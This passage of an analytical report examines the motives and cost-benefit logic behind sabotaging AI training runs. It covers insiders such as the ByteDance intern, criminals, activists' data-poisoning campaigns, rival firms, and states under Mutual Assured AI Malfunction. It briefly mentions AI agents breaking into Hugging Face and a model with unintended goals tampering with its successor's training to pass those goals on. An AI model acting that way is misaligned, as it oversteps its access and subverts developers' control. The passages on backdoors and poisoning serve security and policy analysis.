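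## Companies, insiders, criminals and activists: motives and known cases

Rival companies have a motive for sabotage, but the best-documented cases of damage to AI training involve people who worked for the victim. Banerjee and Aarne leave rival companies off their list of who is likely to attack the integrity of AI models. They list states first, then insiders (people with legitimate access), terrorist organisations, and AI systems that have developed goals their makers didn't intend. They rate insiders and terrorists as moderately likely to try, and leave criminals out because other crimes pay better.

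The condition for a profitable attack, p × G > c + q × F, ranks the groups somewhat differently when it covers delays and stolen computing time as well as attacks on integrity. The table starts with the group most likely to interfere with a training cluster.

| Attacker | Gain (G) | Cost (c) | Chance of identification (q) | Penalty (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | More computing power, revenge, or payment from outside | Very low | High once colleagues suspect tampering | Dismissal, damages, prison |
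| Criminal | Stolen computing time or a ransom | Low if the cluster is badly protected | Low for an anonymous group abroad | Prison |
| Activist | Publicity, or slower progress in AI generally | Low for poisoned text, higher for a physical attack | High for an open campaign | Little for publishing text, prison for arson |
| Rival company | A share of the victim's lost sales | High | Grows with the number of people who know | Prosecution, lawsuits, lost customers and a lower share price |

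### Why a large company has too much to lose

There is no well-known public case of one AI developer sabotaging another's training. This is weak evidence that such sabotage is rare, because a victim may mistake it for an ordinary fault, or recognise it and keep quiet to protect its reputation. The amounts of money involved are a better reason to expect few attacks.

In the six-week example, the attacking company made about $190 million. Suppose the attack costs $10 million and has a 50% chance of success, so the expected profit before any penalty is $85 million. If exposure took 1% off the value of a company worth $1 trillion, its owners would lose $10 billion, so any chance of identification above 0.85% would make the attack unprofitable. A company can hardly count on keeping the risk that low, because the hackers, the managers who paid them and anyone who later falls out with the company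 could all reveal the attack.

A smaller company has less to lose from being exposed. If it is worth $5 billion and exposure would cost it a tenth of that, the same attack is worth making as long as the chance of identification is below 17%. But a small developer is unlikely to make $190 million in profit from a leader's delay, because most of the customers would go to the other leaders. If the delay earned it only $20 million, the expected gain would just cover the cost of the attack, even with no risk of identification.

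A company has more to gain from stealing a rival's work than from sabotaging it. The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) reports that a jury convicted Linwei Ding of taking more than 2,000 pages of confidential Google documents about the chips and software used to train large models. According to prosecutors, Ding secretly worked with two Chinese technology firms while employed at Google, and later founded his own company in China. Stolen designs could help such a company build a computing cluster, but ruining a training run at Google would not.

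### Spoiling what a copier can learn

Developers can also make their models less useful to rivals that train their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation. When Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that MiniMax and other Chinese developers had copied Claude's answers on a large scale, it said it was working on safeguards to make those answers less useful to unauthorised copiers without worsening the service for ordinary customers. OpenAI took a milder step in 2024 when it hid the full reasoning of its o1 model from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Neither announcement included a measurement of the effect on copies.

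Deliberately spoiled answers can affect a rival's model much as poisoned data does. But the developer changes only its own product's answers and never enters the rival's systems, and the rival can avoid the harm by not copying. The cost and legal risk are therefore small, so the measure can be worthwhile even if it barely slows the copier. The main danger is that the developer mistakes ordinary customers for copiers and gives them worse answers.

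This defence has a limit. A developer that hid a backdoor in its answers, hoping that copiers would train on them, could harm the copiers' customers, who had copied nothing. That would be much closer to sabotage than to protecting a product.

### The ByteDance case

ByteDance says that an intern on its commercial technology team, Tian Keyu, tampered with code in June and July 2024 to disrupt model training for a research project. According to the company, he was unhappy with how the team allocated its resources. ByteDance dismissed him in August and informed his university.

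The case became public in October, when social media posts claimed the sabotage had involved more than 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these claims "seriously exaggerated" and said its commercial projects, online business and large models were unaffected (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*).

The two rumoured figures are at least consistent with each other. At $2 per chip-hour, 8,000 chips would cost about $23 million for June and July, so a loss in the tens of millions would mean that nearly all their work in those months was wasted. ByteDance later sued for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), roughly a twentieth of that cost and enough to pay for 1,000 chips for 23 days at the same rate. According to TechNode, legal experts thought the claim matched the company's direct losses, including wasted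 computing power. The amount claimed is probably a better guide than the rumours, because a company that sues has little reason to understate its loss.

A Beijing court accepted the suit on 25 November 2024 (Xu, 2024, *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern Accused of AI Model Training*). ByteDance also wanted 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology. Mo and Goh, writing for Reuters, call it unusual for a Chinese company to sue an intern, especially for so much money. According to Marketing-Interactive's *ByteDance sues former intern for US$1.1m over code attack on model training*, ByteDance insiders told a Chinese newspaper that the company had first left the matter to the university. They said it went to court because Tian denied any wrongdoing and blamed another intern. Tian now says he never blamed anyone else.

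The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for breach of contract. It rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million yuan and its demand for an apology, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Phoenix. The text of the ruling isn't public. 凤凰网科技 reports that Tian also lost all his internship pay, while Tian describes the 500,000 yuan as equal to that pay plus some of the company's legal costs. ByteDance appealed, and no decision seems to have been reported by early December 2026.

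### Three accounts of the same sabotage

In October 2026, Tian gave his own version in a podcast. A written statement bearing the names of several former colleagues then began to circulate. 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute, compares the podcast and the statement with ByteDance's notices.

| | ByteDance | Tian | Statement in the former colleagues' names |
|---|---|---|---|
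| When | June and July 2024 | About five times in about ten days | March to July 2024 |
| Target | A research project of his team | One other intern's programs | An image project, then a video project |
| Motive | Dissatisfaction with the allocation of resources | To stop an intern who was taking other people's computing power | His own project was short of computing power |

No court has confirmed the allegations in the statement. 凤凰网科技 looked into three of the people named in it and found that all three had been interns at ByteDance and two were joint first authors on the video project, Goku. Because they were involved, they are well-informed witnesses but also have a grievance.

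According to the statement, Tian's own image project and Goku had about the same number of chips when Goku began in April. In June, ByteDance started to favour Goku and gave it most of the newly rented chips. By the same account, the attacks shifted towards Goku between May and July. If that is right, it roughly fits contest theory's prediction that people sabotage their strongest rival, although the attacks began to shift before the chips did.

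According to the statement, staff long mistook the sabotage for ordinary technical trouble. At first, Goku's training stopped every day or two. Later, it could hardly run for two or three hours, and spikes in the loss made experiments useless. For a month or two, teams in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching it around the clock. Tian allegedly attended the meetings where they discussed possible causes, so he knew what they would check next. On 30 July, a colleague noticed strange changes to the training software on one machine, and the log-in records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it. The next day, another colleague found suspicious code among Tian's files.

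If this account is accurate, the sabotage went on for four or five months, far longer than the five weeks in the worked example. The team noticed early that something was wrong but blamed faults in the hardware, data or code. Once someone suspected tampering, finding the evidence took only two days.

Tian gives a very different account, though it also concerns computing power. He says another intern was occupying colleagues' chips and shutting down their programs, and that complaints to the team's leader had changed nothing. IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, which relays his Bloomberg interview, reports that he stopped the other intern's programs to free computing power for other researchers. He admits this was wrong and denies he needed the chips himself.

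The motive in all three accounts was therefore competition for chips inside one company, and none involves an outside competitor. This competition is more direct than competition in a market. The number of chips is fixed in the short run, so one team gets more only if another gets less, and each team can easily see who is ahead. But a company can change how the rewards are divided, which no one in the AI market can do. If people did complain to Tian's team leader, as he claims, a quick and open decision about the chips might have prevented the sabotage with very little effort.

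### What insiders risk

An insider doesn't have to break in, so the attack takes little more than time. Suppose extra computing power is worth 300,000 yuan to an employee's career and the tampering has an 80% chance of success. If the only penalty is a bill for 500,000 yuan, the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty as long as the chance of identification is below 48%. If the employee also faces prison and would pay another 5 million yuan to avoid it, that threshold drops to about 4%.

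Insiders who damage a company's AI models can face prison. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reports on Beijing's first criminal case over damage to AI models. Wang, an engineer in a company's AI drama department, had to stop using an old cluster after the department's data moved to a new one. On 3 September 2024 he logged in to the old cluster with his earlier password and found that his department's folder was gone. He then ordered the system to delete everything in the AI games department's folder.

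The deletion ran for more than 17 hours before the company's staff stopped it. It affected about 89 terabytes of data, including models and their training data, and halted all of the department's research projects. A court sentenced Wang to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay about 204,000 yuan. He lost his appeal on 26 June 2026. The case shows how much damage one employee can do, but it is weak evidence about incentives because the report gives no motive and Wang didn't work in the games department.

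Wang had to pay less than half as much as Tian, but he also went to prison, whereas ByteDance's case against Tian has been civil. Part of the reason for this difference may be that a mass deletion is easy to prove. Interference with training that already fails often is harder to prove, because the victim has to show which failures were deliberate and what they cost.

Career damage may deter some people less than companies expect, although Tian's case alone proves little. A few months after he was dismissed over sabotage, a paper with him as first author won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. By October 2026, investors had put nearly $30 million into his new company, at a valuation of about $200 million.

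Banerjee and Aarne also warn about executives. A chief executive has no reason to make the company's model worse but might want it to be secretly loyal to them. Executives can often override security rules, explain unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review of their own conduct. Banerjee and Aarne compare this danger to the frauds at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron. Those cases show that people at the top of a company can deceive others for years, but none involved tampering with an AI model. Junior engineers seem the more immediate concern, because they work directly with the data and weights and attract less attention.

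AI systems that help write a developer's code have some of the same access as its employees. Banerjee and Aarne worry that a model with unintended goals could tamper with the training of its successor to pass those goals on, though they think current models probably lack the ability. In 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but commercial rivalry was not the cause.

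### Criminals want the chips to keep running

Banerjee and Aarne expect financially motivated criminals to prefer theft and ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In one scheme they consider, investment firms rely on a model for advice, and an attacker biases it in favour of certain shares and buys them before the firms do. But the attacker couldn't predict how much the advice would move prices, and regulators watch for unusual trades. Betting against the developer's own shares is simpler but not very lucrative. If news of a ruined run lowered the share price by 1%, a bet of $100 million would earn only $1 million.

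One set of attacks supports their view of what criminals want. In 2024, the security company Oligo reported attacks it called ShadowRay on servers running Ray, a free program that spreads AI work over many machines. The intruders used the servers to mine cryptocurrency, earning digital money by having the computers solve puzzles. They had enough control to alter a model in training, but there is no sign that they tried.

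Mining cryptocurrency with stolen computing time brings in a modest but dependable income. At $2 per chip-hour, renting 1,000 chips for 30 days would cost $1.44 million. Mining must normally earn less than that, or the owners would mine with the chips instead of renting them out. But the thief pays for neither chips nor electricity, so almost all of the income is profit, and it continues until someone notices. A miner therefore wants the cluster to keep running, though mining slows the machines and may still delay the victim's work.

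Extortion could be much more profitable, which weakens the case for leaving criminals out of a wider list of saboteurs. In the worked example, the competitor made only about $190 million from the victim's $960 million loss. A criminal who locks the checkpoints can demand money directly from the victim, who might pay a large sum to avoid the rest of the loss.

The size of the ransom depends on the age of the newest backup the criminal can't reach. If that backup is five weeks old, the developer could lose five weeks of training. If it is a day old, repeating the lost training costs about $4.8 million on a cluster of 100,000 chips, and the developer has little reason to pay much more than that plus the cost of cleaning up the cluster. Banerjee and Aarne are right that criminals have little use for a subtly damaged model, but developers still can't ignore them, because a criminal group can also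 make money by stopping a run.

### Activists and terrorist groups

Activists may value publicity more than damage, and some operate openly. In 2024, researchers at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a free tool that makes small changes to artworks so that image models trained on them learn the wrong things. They wanted to make it more expensive for developers to use art without permission. In 2026, a campaign called Poison Fountain asked website owners to feed faulty material to the programs that collect training text for AI companies. There appears to be no public evidence that either has made a leading model measurably worse.

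Activists who want to make a model worse at everything have a harder task than an attacker who plants a backdoor. The 250 documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues affected a model only when the trigger appeared, and general damage probably takes far more material. Developers can also learn from an open campaign what to filter out. But publishing nonsense on one's own website costs almost nothing and is probably legal in most countries, so activists have little reason to stop even if it doesn't work.

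The Soufan Center, which researches security and extremism, surveyed online comments about new data centres for *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (2025). It found that threats to sabotage the centres had multiplied over the previous year, but it gave no count and still treated attacks on AI data centres as a future danger. Its closest example was in Kathmandu, where demonstrators set fire to a data centre and disrupted internet access across Nepal. The building wasn't an AI data centre, and the protests had much broader causes, including corruption and unemployment.

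Many of the people making these threats fear for their jobs. Calls to destroy data centres before the centres destroy people's livelihoods were among the most common messages The Soufan Center found. Others object to the noise, the water use, the electricity bills or the companies' owners. Most local opponents campaign by ordinary means, such as speaking at public meetings. Someone who wants a quieter town or a lower electricity bill has no particular interest in training runs, and would be just as hostile to a data centre used only to answer customers' questions.

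Terrorist groups have stronger motives for violence but, according to Banerjee and Aarne, limited money and technical skill. Banerjee and Aarne expect them to make crude attempts to poison public data, which developers can detect fairly easily, and consider them less likely than states to succeed. AI tools that find and exploit software flaws could narrow that difference. The Soufan Center says foreign governments and domestic extremists could reinforce each other. A government that wanted to damage a data centre and deny responsibility might encourage people who already had their own reasons to attack it.

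## Why a state might sabotage another state's AI projects

A government might sabotage a foreign AI project because it fears what the rival government could do with the finished system, even if it would earn nothing from the delay. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, builds a theory of deterrence on this fear, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War, when each superpower held back from a nuclear attack because the other could still strike back. Under MAIM, states hold back from seeking dominance through AI because they expect their rivals to sabotage the attempt.

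The theory applies equally well whether the United States or China leads, though most of the debate is about a scenario in which the United States leads and China is the saboteur. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang asked how the United States might respond if Beijing took the lead when they presented the theory to a wider public in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*.

### The argument step by step

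The argument has five steps:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, could overpower all its rivals.
2. A state that built superintelligence and then lost control of it would endanger everyone, including its rivals.
3. States are able to sabotage one another's AI projects before completion.
4. A state that sees a rival getting close will therefore sabotage the project instead of waiting.
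5. Because every state expects this, none makes a bid for dominance.

The first step depends on how large a lead one state could gain. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect the decisive lead to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year. At that speed, if a rival starts its own recursion seven months after the leader, the leader will already have done research that would have taken almost six years at the old pace.

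Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that such a gap will open. Progress may stay gradual, China could steal the leader's model, and nuclear forces could probably survive an AI-assisted first strike. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND political scientist Mazarr also expects many small advances, arriving at different times in different fields. Even a large lead in research would take years to become military strength, because people still have to test discoveries and manufacture weapons. That seems a good reason to doubt sudden dominance, but Mazarr also accepts that perceptions matter at least as much as reality. A government could attack because it wrongly believed that its rival was about to become unbeatable.

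A state that trusts its rival's intentions may still fear that the rival will lose control of its AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a mathematical model of the race in which the follower suffers the full harm if the leader's AI turns out to be uncontrollable, so staying out of the race offers no protection. Tampering that made a model less reliable might also weaken the training that keeps it under control, so a state with this fear would do better to delay the rival's project than to plant a hidden fault.

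For the third step, Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest data centres give off so much heat that builders can't easily put them underground, that most laboratories have weak security against a determined state, and that a powerful country could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting the data centres, laboratories and chip supply would take effort that developers would otherwise put into competing.

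Even if all of this is right, the fourth and fifth steps can fail. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the argument as three claims and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones hold. It gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence, a 60% chance that China will then set American AI back by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down instead of risking a world war. Together, these estimates imply about a 25% chance that all three claims hold. Raising each estimate by ten percentage points gives 39%, and lowering each by ten gives 15%. There are no past cases to check these estimates against, but they illustrate how a theory can seem plausible at every step and still probably be wrong.

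### From spying to open war

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rank the possible attacks by severity, so that a state can start with mild ones and escalate if they fail.

| Rung | What the attacking state does | What the other state notices |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Gathers details of the rival's AI projects | Nothing, if it goes well |
| Covert sabotage | Uses insiders or hackers to tamper with data, weights or the training process | Disappointing results or unexplained faults |
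| Overt cyberattack | Disables cooling systems or power supplies | An obvious attack, though perhaps not its source |
| Physical attack | Strikes data centres | An act that could start a war |
| Wider hostilities | Threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI | Open conflict |

Covert sabotage is the step on the escalation ladder that affects the accuracy of a training run. The attacks above it stop or destroy machines, which delays a model without making it worse.

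Delaney's own list also includes hiring criminals to cut cables or damage grid connections, killing leading AI researchers, and detonating nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere, which would wreck electronics across the United States. He expects China to be much less likely to use the more severe methods.

The risk of war explains most of that difference. In the earlier condition for a profitable attack, p × G > c + q × F, the penalty F for a state is mainly retaliation. Suppose the attacking state values a six-month delay to its rival at 10 and would lose 1,000 in a war. If covert sabotage has a 0.1% chance of leading to war, the expected loss is 1, and the attack may be worthwhile even if it often fails. If a missile strike has a 10% chance, the expected loss is 100, so the state would have to value the delay ten times as much before considering a strike.

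### Can a state tell when to attack?

To stop a project before it becomes dangerous, a state has to know how far the project has got. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) gives four reasons to expect mistakes. First, spies can count chips and data centres, but new algorithms may matter just as much. DeepSeek's R1, which needed much less money and infrastructure than leading American models, surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. Second, progress may come in bursts, faster than intelligence services can report it. Third, at least a dozen American laboratories work on advanced models, some of them at several sites. Fourth, a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its secrets too, so the rival may treat even monitoring as an attack.

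A state can miss a breakthrough or attack a harmless project. Arnold, who teaches political science at Virginia Commonwealth University, imagines American officials watching China stockpile advanced chips for a national cloud service and concluding that China is racing ahead in AI.

False alarms could outnumber correct ones even with good intelligence. Suppose 5 out of 100 large foreign projects are bids for dominance, and a state's analysts flag 90% of those but also 10% of the others. They would flag about 14 projects, of which 9 or 10 would be harmless.

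In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that a state could say where the limit lies. A rival can move towards automated research in small steps, none of which looks serious enough to justify an attack. A model that gets better at writing software also gets better at AI research, whether or not anyone intended it, and its developers can extend its abilities after training. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because without inspections the threatening state can't tell when the rival has passed the limit.

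In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja propose that a large fleet of AI systems building its own successors without human involvement should count as crossing the line. They say most projections put superintelligence months or years after that point, which would leave time to act. They also argue that a vague line can deter. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response, yet no rival has brought down its power grid. If talks fail to make the line clear, a state can use early, limited sabotage to show a rival that it has gone too far.

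The comparison with the power grid is weaker than it looks, because everyone notices a blackout, whereas AI takes over research gradually, inside companies that have commercial reasons to keep quiet about it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue more convincingly that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, but that doesn't help a government decide when to attack.

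Uncertainty about whether a rival's project is dangerous matters less for attacks that only reduce a model's accuracy. A missile strike on a harmless project could start a war, but making its model slightly worse would not if nobody traced the problem to sabotage. A government might therefore secretly tamper with a project on much weaker evidence than it would want before a strike. However, it would need more detailed information about the project's operations, including which training run mattered and who had access to it.

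### Does sabotage only buy time?

Abecassis argues that developers watch a model's performance closely during pre-training, so they would probably notice interference and return to an earlier checkpoint. Attacks on hardware are also unlikely to reach every chip, especially if the chips are of different types and belong to different companies. In two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, he often saw the American and Chinese teams secretly sabotage each other's projects, which slowed both sides but did not stop them.

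He is right about large losses of accuracy. Small losses caused by poisoned data can go unnoticed, as the earlier comparison of detection methods showed, but they are of limited use to a state that fears domination. Six weeks of progress is within the uncertainty of a single model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so an attack might set the leader back that far without anyone being sure of it. But that would remove only about a fifth of a seven-month lead. To remove the whole lead, the state would have to succeed five times without any delay to its own projects.

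A company could be satisfied with delaying a rival by six weeks, because it might win a few large contracts in that time. A state that wants to preserve the balance of power needs a much longer delay, and the damage needed to cause one is hard to hide.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for RAND, raise a related objection. A state that gives up its project loses the project, and a state that suffers sabotage loses it too, so it may as well try. In simple terms, racing pays if

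(1 − s) × G > C + s × P

where s is the chance that sabotage stops the project, G is the gain from winning, C is the cost of the project and P is any further harm the saboteur inflicts. Suppose G is 100 and C is 10. If the saboteur can only stop the project, P is zero and racing pays unless s exceeds 90%. If P is 50, the threshold falls to 60%, and if P is 200, it falls to 30%.

Deterrence scholars distinguish denial, which makes a forbidden action likely to fail, from punishment, which leaves the actor worse off even if the action succeeds. Covert sabotage works only by denial, and Abecassis thinks it can't come close to guaranteeing failure, so MAIM would have to rely on punishing the rival in other ways, with a much greater risk of war.

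The calculation also assumes that a state loses nothing if its rival wins. Suppose instead that the rival will win unless this state does, and that this state loses 50 if the rival wins. It then loses 50 if it holds back or if sabotage stops its project, so only racing gives it a chance to avoid that loss. The threshold rises from 90% to about 93% when P is zero, and from 60% to 70% when P is 50. The threat of sabotage therefore works better if the threatening state also limits its own project. Delaney thinks that a China worried enough to sabotage American AI would probably accept such limits.

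Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping superintelligence. A state that fears sabotage has to spend money on protection instead of research, and it may avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it refuses to negotiate and keeps fortifying its data centres, its rivals at least learn what it intends. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to last only some years, until states can agree on limits and check that others keep them.

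This is a reasonable defence of a more modest policy, but it gives up part of the original promise. A leader that spends more on protection is still racing and may win.

### Why hidden damage makes a poor threat

Deterrence works by changing what a rival expects. A government that reduces the accuracy of a foreign model tries to keep the developer from noticing, so if it succeeds, the rival's expectations don't change.

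*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a game-theoretic model of two states that each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The model accounts for the size of the lead, because the front-runner may be able to pause from a position of strength while the other side is tempted to cut corners. The paper also discusses earlier work by Katzke and Futerman, which treats the race as a trust dilemma in which each state would like to pause, but only if the other does too. The table shows one state's payoffs in such a dilemma, with invented numbers.

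| | The other state pauses | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state pauses | 4 | 0 |
| This state races | 3 | 1 |

With these payoffs, a state should pause only if it believes the other is more than 50% likely to pause. If a state that has paused can sabotage one that races, racing alone is worth 2 instead of 3, and pausing while the other races is worth 0.5 instead of 0. A state should then pause if it believes the other is more than 20% likely to pause, so the possibility of sabotage makes restraint much easier.

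But this works only if both states know about the sabotage. If the racing state blames its poor results on bad data or a poor training recipe, it will still expect a payoff of 3 the next time. Secret sabotage can even make restraint harder. If both states also secretly damage each other's permitted projects, so that pausing together is worth 3 instead of 4, the required level of trust rises from 20% to 33%.

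Wildeford and Delaney list the difficulty of identifying the attacker among MAIM's weaknesses. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this criticism applies to threats of retaliation, which need a known culprit. Under MAIM, states instead threaten to stop a project in advance, and a state can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out.

They are right about the culprit, but a victim that never suspects sabotage will not fear it. Their answer works best when a state makes a general threat, letting its rivals know that it can reach their training clusters and might do so. The rivals may then suspect sabotage whenever a model disappoints, even if it failed for ordinary reasons.

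A state could also get around this problem by revealing the damage later. Delaney points out that China could plant a backdoor in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and that the United States might then be unable to trust the model for military work. A false claim is easy to make and hard to disprove.

A state could try to deter a rival by claiming to have planted a backdoor in its model, but the rival need not believe this, because a false claim is easy to make. The state could prove a true claim by revealing the trigger. The developer could then look for the hidden behaviour and try to remove it, though it would still not know whether there were others. A backdoor may deter better than lowered accuracy, because the attacker can announce it without having to show that a mediocre model would otherwise have been good. Announcing either kind of sabotage also identifies the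 attacker, which removes the main advantage of acting in secret.

### Does the threat make war more likely?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict MAIM and also recommend it, but their prediction could be right even if MAIM is bad policy. Delaney compares three outcomes: a war that goes nuclear, a negotiated slowdown, and an American race to superintelligence that China doesn't try to stop. Which policy is best depends on how likely each outcome is, how bad a nuclear war would be, and whether researchers could make superintelligence safe without extra time.

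Mazarr thinks that MAIM turns the logic of the Cold War upside down. MAD was fairly stable because neither side could win by striking first, whereas MAIM needs first strikes to work. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for the nuclear case. A first strike becomes worthwhile when the prize exceeds

(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage if it doesn't, and I is the cost of making the attempt. If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize has to exceed about 12 when π is 90%, but 910 when π is 10%. Weapons that can survive an attack therefore keep the peace by making π small.

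In the model, a race to general AI has no such safeguard, because a leader that succeeds leaves its rival unable to retaliate. MAIM tries to supply one by threatening the leader's project before it is finished. That creates a deadline, and a state that thinks the deadline is near has a reason to attack even if it isn't sure. Arnold describes how fear could escalate, with each side wanting to attack first because it expects the other to. Rehman and colleagues warn of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

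A state that sabotages a rival also risks retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the Trump administration said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and American leaders might in turn dismiss China's threats as a bluff. According to Mazarr, a credible attack on American AI would have to hit hundreds of targets, and neither country can do that to the other without nuclear weapons.

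Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from superintelligence itself. Rehman and colleagues called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja say that description fits the pursuit of total dominance better. They think agreeing on a series of escalating responses in advance is safer than an improvised attack by a frightened government. They expect attitudes toward MAIM to change as leaders understand the stakes, and note that MAD would also have seemed absurd in 1930. *Against racing to AGI* also favors deterrence over racing, partly because the threat of sabotage slows both sides down.

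Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) argue most strongly that a government could panic about a rival's AI whether or not it had heard of the doctrine, and that warnings and limited steps might then prevent something worse. But a public doctrine could also lead military planners to prepare attacks they wouldn't otherwise have prepared, and the other side would see those preparations. MAIM's escalation ladder helps only if both governments agree about what each step means. Covert sabotage is a poor first step because the other government may not notice it.

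Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI, while making their own systems harder to disrupt. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly want an AI industry resilient enough to discourage attacks. MAIM requires nearly the opposite, that each side's projects stay vulnerable, so the two approaches lead to conflicting advice about how well to protect a training cluster.

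### When states would start

A state can take the first step toward sabotage without any special reason. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence services already spy on foreign technology and military hackers already prepare to disrupt it, because that is their job even when the stakes are low. A government could therefore have access to a training cluster long before it decided to damage anything.

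Banerjee and Aarne expect states to start sabotaging rivals' AI projects later, once AI is essential to developing weapons. They see no urgent race to general AI yet between the United States and China. States have usually reserved sabotage for military technology and critical infrastructure, as with the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme. Banerjee and Aarne think AI could soon count as both, and they would then expect sabotage.

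Much of what is known about 2026 fits their view. The disputes between American and Chinese developers that became public were about copying, as in the MiniMax case. Anthropic delayed a training run to protect it from theft, which suggests that it considered theft more pressing than sabotage. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, close to the six months Wildeford and Delaney assumed in their essay. By MAIM's logic, a steady gap of that size gives China little reason to take great risks, especially while it can narrow the gap by copying.

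Mazarr finds that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. Most reports he has seen suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use and spreading open models matter as much as having the best model. If he is right, neither government yet sees itself approaching the kind of defeat that would justify an attack under MAIM.

Other evidence suggests a shorter wait. OpenAI, in a paper on AI and international security, says that research and its own talks with national security leaders suggest AI is already capable enough to begin disrupting international stability. AI developers have an interest in presenting their products as powerful, but governments may hear the same thing from their own advisers. Armed forces adopt AI one task at a time, so it will probably become central to weapons gradually, and a state could reach Banerjee and Aarne's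 threshold without anyone announcing it.

Abecassis asks why states don't already threaten or sabotage each other's AI, apart from restricting chip exports. As with rival companies, the lack of public cases is only weak evidence against covert attacks, but it is much better evidence against overt ones, which outsiders would probably notice. The victim of a state's attack has a further reason to keep quiet, since announcing the attack could reveal how the victim detected it.

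Russia might try to sabotage American AI before China does. Delaney thinks Russia could have more reason to, because it can't otherwise compete. Delaying American projects by a few months would bring China closer to the lead, but Russia would still be far behind. Russia might therefore want to cause more damage and care less about keeping its method secret for later use. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country in Russia's position might even prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting the leaders or stealing their models.

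A conflict over something else could also lead a state to attack sooner. Delaney notes that if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan, an attack on American data centres would seem much less extreme. Either government would then have a reason to attack even if it didn't believe superintelligence was close, because the other side's armed forces would be using the chips in its data centres.

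## What past sabotage and attacks on data centres achieved

No state is publicly known to have sabotaged another's AI training. But states have sabotaged a uranium plant, power grids, engineering software and, in 2026, data centres, and these attacks give some idea of how much time a saboteur can gain.

### Stuxnet

Security researchers discovered the computer worm Stuxnet in June 2010. It targeted Iran's plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges enriched uranium. The worm changed the speed of the centrifuges and showed the operators recordings of normal readings, so the machines seemed to be wearing out on their own. According to the journalist Kim Zetter, Natanz already replaced up to a tenth of its centrifuges each year, which made the extra breakages less suspicious. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the attack may have destroyed about 1,000 of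 roughly 9,000 centrifuges.

Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's uranium enrichment range from almost no time to two years. In 2012 The New York Times reported that Obama administration officials put the delay at 18 months to two years, though they had a reason to present an American operation as a success. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, concluded in 2013 that the evidence of damage was circumstantial and that the attack may even have benefited Iran. Iran kept producing enriched uranium throughout, so measuring the delay requires knowing how much it would have produced without the attack, which nobody can observe.

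After the worm was discovered, the attackers could no longer rely on the same method, because software companies repaired the flaws it had used and Iran knew that a broken centrifuge might mean sabotage. By 2015 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, twice as many as before the attack. It then agreed to cut them to about 6,000 in return for sanctions relief, so the agreement removed about 13 times as many machines as Stuxnet had. Defenders of the operation can reply that it helped give negotiators more time.

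The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in 2013 that Stuxnet showed how hard such attacks are. The attackers needed detailed intelligence about the plant and extensive engineering, requirements that favour strong states over weak ones. He also thought that states find cyberattacks most attractive when deterrence is working, because they want to do some harm without starting a war. That motive fits covert sabotage of AI projects better than Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which requires enough harm to stop a rival.

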